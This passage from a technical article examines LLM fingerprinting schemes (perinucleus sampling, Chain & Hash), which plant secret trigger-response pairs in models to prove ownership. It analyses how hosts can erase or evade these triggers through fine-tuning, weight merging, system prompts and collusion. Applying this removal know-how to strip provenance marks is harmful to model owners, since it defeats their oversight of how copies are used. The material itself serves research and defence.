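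Results can also change a lot when somebody else runs the test. Xu and colleagues found that their Instructional Fingerprinting survived fine-tuning. But in tests reported in *PREE* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme, LoRA fine-tuning on large datasets erased nearly all the fingerprints from both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. Chain & Hash fingerprints could not be embedded in one model, Qwen2.5, even before this fine-tuning. The rival scheme kept more than half of its fingerprints throughout.

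Training in these experiments continued until the loss stopped improving, which may be much longer than in the earlier tests, and the people who ran them had an interest in the outcome. The persistence figures for perinucleus sampling call for the same caution because they come from its inventors. It is reasonable to treat 77 per cent as the share of fingerprints that survives one mild, standard treatment, and to expect fewer to survive if a host is determined to remove them.

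### Merging with another model

A host can also change the weights without any training by merging the marked model with another model of the same architecture. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights. Nasery and colleagues merged a Llama-3.1-8B model carrying 1,024 fingerprints with either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or the unmarked base model. The first column shows the marked model's share of the average.

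| Weight of marked model | Surviving after merging with Instruct (%) | Surviving after merging with base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| 0.8 | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| 0.7 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

They also tried SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. With the Instruct model, the results were almost the same.

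Merging with the base model shrinks every change that the fingerprinting made. At a weight of 0.5, it halves those changes, and about three quarters of the fingerprints still work. Most fingerprint responses must therefore have been clearly more likely than the original answers before the merge. At 0.2, only a fifth of each change remains, and almost nine in ten fingerprints fail. Merging with the Instruct model also adds that model's own changes, which probably explains why 13 percentage points more of the fingerprints fail at equal weights.

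Nasery and colleagues treat a merge as realistic only if it gives the marked model a weight of at least 0.5, arguing that a lower weight would hurt the merged model's utility. That depends on the other model in the merge. A blend of one fifth marked Llama and four fifths Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would probably work well, since the Instruct model is good on its own. But a host who can download Instruct has little reason to blend in a marked base model.

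The threat is more serious when the owner has trained a valuable ability into a model and published only the fingerprinted version. A host could then merge it with a similar public model and look for a merging weight that keeps the ability but loses most of the fingerprints. Such a weight exists only if the ability fades more slowly than the fingerprints. To find out, an owner would have to measure both on the same merged models.

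## How reliably do the fingerprints identify a model behind an API?

An owner who sends keys to a suspect service may wrongly claim a model that somebody else made or miss a copy of its own. Requiring more matches makes false claims rarer but missed copies more common. Nasery and colleagues proved an upper limit on the rate of false claims that holds for any model without the fingerprints.

### How many matches are enough?

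The proof relies on the owner's secret random draw. For each key, the owner picked the response from k candidates with equal probability. If an unmarked model's reply to that key is one of the candidates, the chance that the owner drew it is 1/k, and otherwise it is zero. So the chance of a match on each key is at most 1/k, whatever replies the model tends to give.

An unmarked model gives the secret response a probability of at most 1/k on average over the responses the owner could have drawn. Nasery and colleagues overstate this when they write that any model gives the secret response a probability of at most 1/k. Some unmarked model might answer "Deutsch" to the question about Germany almost every time, and if the owner drew that word, a match is nearly certain. The limit on the average is enough for the proof, as long as nobody built the unmarked model using knowledge of the draw.

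Let M be the number of keys that the owner tests, and S the number of matches from an unmarked model. S is a sum of M independent terms, each equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so its average is at most M/k. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such sums, limits the chance that S exceeds its average by s or more:

P(S ≥ average + s) ≤ exp(−2s²/M)

To reach m matches, S has to exceed its average by at least m − M/k. Putting that in place of s gives

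false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

This holds only when m is larger than M/k. With the paper's width of k = 3, it gives these limits:

| Keys tested (M) | Matches (m) | m − M/3 | Exponent | Limit on false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.67 | −8.89 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 60 | 26.67 | −14.2 | 0.0000007 |
| 100 | 40 | 6.67 | −0.89 | 0.41 |

Matches on all ten tested keys are good evidence against one service. But an owner who applied that rule to 1,000 unrelated services could expect up to 0.14 false claims in total, and might prefer to test more keys. Sixty matches out of 100 are far stronger evidence than ten out of ten, despite the 40 misses.

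As the share of matches falls to a third, the exponent goes to zero and the bound rises to 1, where it is uninformative. Below a third, the formula gives small numbers again because it squares a negative difference, but those numbers are meaningless. Above a third, an owner can make up for a low match rate by testing more keys. For example, 400 matches out of 1,000 give a bound of 0.00014, the same as ten out of ten.

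The bound is also pessimistic. Its worst case is an unmarked model that answers every key with one of the owner's three candidates, which real models seldom do. The base Llama model gave the secret responses an average probability of 0.014. An unmarked model that matched at that rate would produce ten or more matches out of a hundred about twice in a million tests, yet the bound gives no guarantee at ten matches. An owner could rely on measured rates like this, as Russinovich and colleagues do for Chain & Hash, but the claim would then depend on how closely the suspect model resembles the models the owner measured.

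Widening the window from k = 3 to k = 10 would have given a much better guarantee, lowering the limit for 40 matches out of 100 from 0.41 to about 0.000000015. Since a width of 10 seems to have barely reduced utility, k = 3 looks like a poor choice for an owner who expects hosts to damage some of the fingerprints.

Nasery and colleagues also ran the check on six marked and 14 unmarked models, and found that ten fingerprints were enough for a good trade-off between false claims and missed copies. But 14 models are too few to measure a low error rate. Even with no false claims among them, the true rate of false claims could be as high as 19 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The low rates come from the mathematics, and the test mainly shows that real models don't behave unexpectedly. At ten fingerprints per check, a stock of 24,576 would last for about 2,450 checks, if the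 owner uses each one once and none fail.

### System prompts and sampling temperature

Most services put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's input. It might tell the model to be polite or to discuss only the company's products. The host usually writes it without fingerprints in mind, but adding text before the key changes the model's next-token probabilities.

In a model with 1,024 fingerprints, adding a system prompt cut detection from 99.2 to 55.1 per cent. When Nasery and colleagues included such prompts in the fingerprint training, detection recovered to 98.5 per cent. Even the lower figure would usually be enough for a claim, because 55 matches out of 100 put the false positive rate below one in 10,000.

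Russinovich and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the published perinucleus code on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the default settings. Every fingerprint worked under the prompt "You are a helpful AI assistant", but fewer than 10 per cent worked under prompts that changed the style of the answers, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. That is well below a third, so the owner could not use the bound to support a claim, however many keys they tested.

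An option in the code that uses the model's chat format restored detection to about 90 per cent, but the model then stopped reliably following its system prompt on ordinary requests. That would be a serious fault in a commercial model, and the OpenLLM score might not reflect it, because its six benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than whether a model follows its system prompt. The 98.5 per cent figure may therefore come with a drawback that the utility results don't measure.

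Russinovich and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own scheme, Chain & Hash, and they describe the test only briefly. But they found the same weakness in Chain & Hash. Without varied system prompts in training, its fingerprints failed completely under the pirate prompt and under one that restricted the model to talking about the weather. With varied prompts in training, the probability that the model gave the expected response to a natural question averaged 82.8 per cent across seven prompts. For random-token questions, it stayed above 99 per cent. The problem seems to affect planted pairs in general, and to be worse for keys that look like ordinary questions, because a model has learned to let its instructions shape its answers to such questions and the fingerprint requires it to make exceptions.

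A host also chooses the sampling temperature. The persistence tests match a service that always picks the most likely token. If a service samples tokens instead, a working fingerprint produces its response only some of the time, and less often at higher temperatures.

Suppose a marked model gives the secret response a probability of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over twenty tokens. The owner sees a match 99.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 80 per cent at 1, and 31 per cent at 2. But hosts have reason to avoid high temperatures, which soon make every reply incoherent.

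As a remedy, Nasery and colleagues suggest using two responses for each key. If either one counts as a match, a marked copy is more likely to pass, but so is an unmarked model. The limit on an unmarked model's chance of matching each key doubles from 1/k to 2/k. At k = 3 the limit would be two thirds, so an owner who wants to keep the original guarantee would need a wider window.

### Proving a claim to somebody else

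The false positive bound assumes that the owner honestly drew the responses before looking at the suspect model. Nasery and colleagues borrow the idea behind Chain & Hash to stop a dishonest owner from passing off a rival model's replies as fingerprints. The owner makes the random draw using a cryptographic hash of the keys and a secret number. In a dispute, the owner reveals the number. A judge can then run the base model to find the candidates, recompute the hash and check that it selects the claimed responses.

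This works best if the hash covers the whole list of keys, as in Chain & Hash. If each response depended only on its own key and the secret number, a cheat could try keys one at a time on the rival's model and keep the ones that matched. Each key would have a one-in-three chance of matching whenever the model's reply was among the three candidates. When every response depends on every key, the cheat can't select keys individually and has to be lucky with the entire list.

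The owner must therefore fix the whole list of keys before computing the first response, and cannot add a key later without redoing the rest. The list must also be long. With ten keys and three candidates each, a cheat would match all ten about once in 59,000 attempts, and a computer can try that many secret numbers almost instantly. The chance of matching 90 keys out of 100 is less than one in 10³¹ per attempt.

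Proving a claim this way uses up every key on the list. An owner with 24,576 fingerprints could divide them into 245 lists of 100 and use one list per dispute.

The hash can't settle a dispute in which both sides have planted fingerprints. A host who takes a fingerprinted model can train its own fingerprint pairs into it, and both claims will then pass. Russinovich and colleagues decide such cases in favor of the claimant whose fingerprints work on the earliest public version of the model, since that version won't contain pairs added later.

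### When hosts pool their copies

When an owner gives each host a copy with different fingerprints, hosts can work together to compare their copies' answers and treat any disagreement as a possible fingerprint. If each fingerprint were in only one copy, they could find them all this way.

Nasery and colleagues therefore let the copies overlap. The owner creates a pool of fingerprints and adds each one to each copy independently with a fixed probability p. Any group of copies will then share some fingerprints. The researchers assume that cooperating hosts return any answer that all their copies give. This is reasonable if the hosts can find fingerprints only by comparing copies, because an answer that all the copies share looks normal, and refusing such answers would make the service useless.

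After querying the service, the owner scores each copy by how many of the detected fingerprints it contains. The copy with the highest score is the main suspect. Apart from chance matches, every detected fingerprint must have come from at least one of the cooperating hosts' copies. If three hosts cooperate, at least one of their copies must therefore contain a third or more of the detected fingerprints. An innocent copy contains only about a fraction p of them. As long as p is below a third, a guilty copy should have the highest score, whatever the hosts do when their copies disagree.

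The February 2025 version of the paper mistakenly calculates the expected scores from the number of copies. A score is a number of fingerprints, so the calculation should use the pool size instead. For a host who isn't colluding, the expected score is p times the pool size for the host's own copy and p² times the pool size for any other copy. With p = 0.243 and a pool of 2,048, these are about 498 and 121. The error is easy to miss because the simulation also has 2,048 copies.

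In that simulation, three of the 2,048 hosts colluded, and p was 0.243. The owner's detection was nearly perfect once the pool exceeded 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy. With a pool of that size, any three copies would share about 29 fingerprints. An innocent copy would contain about seven of those on average, and almost never all of them. A model can easily hold 500 fingerprints, so the result is practical, although it covers only the kinds of behaviour the simulation included.

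Nasery and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers any behaviour consistent with their assumption, but it requires far more fingerprints. The constants in the proof give these numbers for 2,048 copies and a 1 per cent chance of failure:

| Colluding hosts | Pool needed | Fingerprints per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 33,500 | about 5,600 |
| 4 | about 850,000 | about 106,000 |

No copy has to hold the whole pool, so the number of fingerprints per copy is what matters. The most that anyone has put into one model with this method is 24,576. Handling three colluders requires well under that number per copy, but four would require more than four times as many as that record.

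The number of fingerprints needed grows so fast because the owner can count on seeing only those that all the colluding copies share. In the three-host calculation, each copy contains a sixth of the pool, so the three share one fingerprint in 216. With four hosts, each copy contains an eighth, and all four share only one in 4,096. The calculated numbers of fingerprints are sufficient, and the simulation suggests that an owner could manage with far fewer. But the calculation assumes that every planted fingerprint works. If fine-tuning independently erased a third of the fingerprints in each of three copies, only about 30 per cent of the shared ones would still work in all three.

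Older research on marking copies of digital files found designs that need far fewer marks. In *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, Peikert, shelat and Smith describe a code by Boneh and Shaw whose length grows with the cube of the number of colluders. Going from three colluders to four would make such a code about 2.4 times as long, whereas the pool in the theorem becomes 25 times as large. Unlike a file's marks, a model's fingerprints can wear off or affect the rest of the model. But the code's slower growth suggests that a better way of assigning fingerprints to copies could reduce the pool considerably.

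Russinovich and colleagues propose a more orderly assignment for Chain & Hash, in which every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. N copies then need at least N(N − 1) fingerprints, or about 4.2 million for 2,048 copies, with about 4,100 in each. The number per copy is similar to that in the three-host theorem, but the pool is more than a hundred times as large. Random assignment needs a smaller pool because many copies can share the same fingerprint.

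None of these guarantees applies to hosts who withhold answers their copies agree on. A host acting alone may also try to avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (September 2025), by several of the same authors, found that a determined host could completely defeat verification of this scheme while keeping the model useful.
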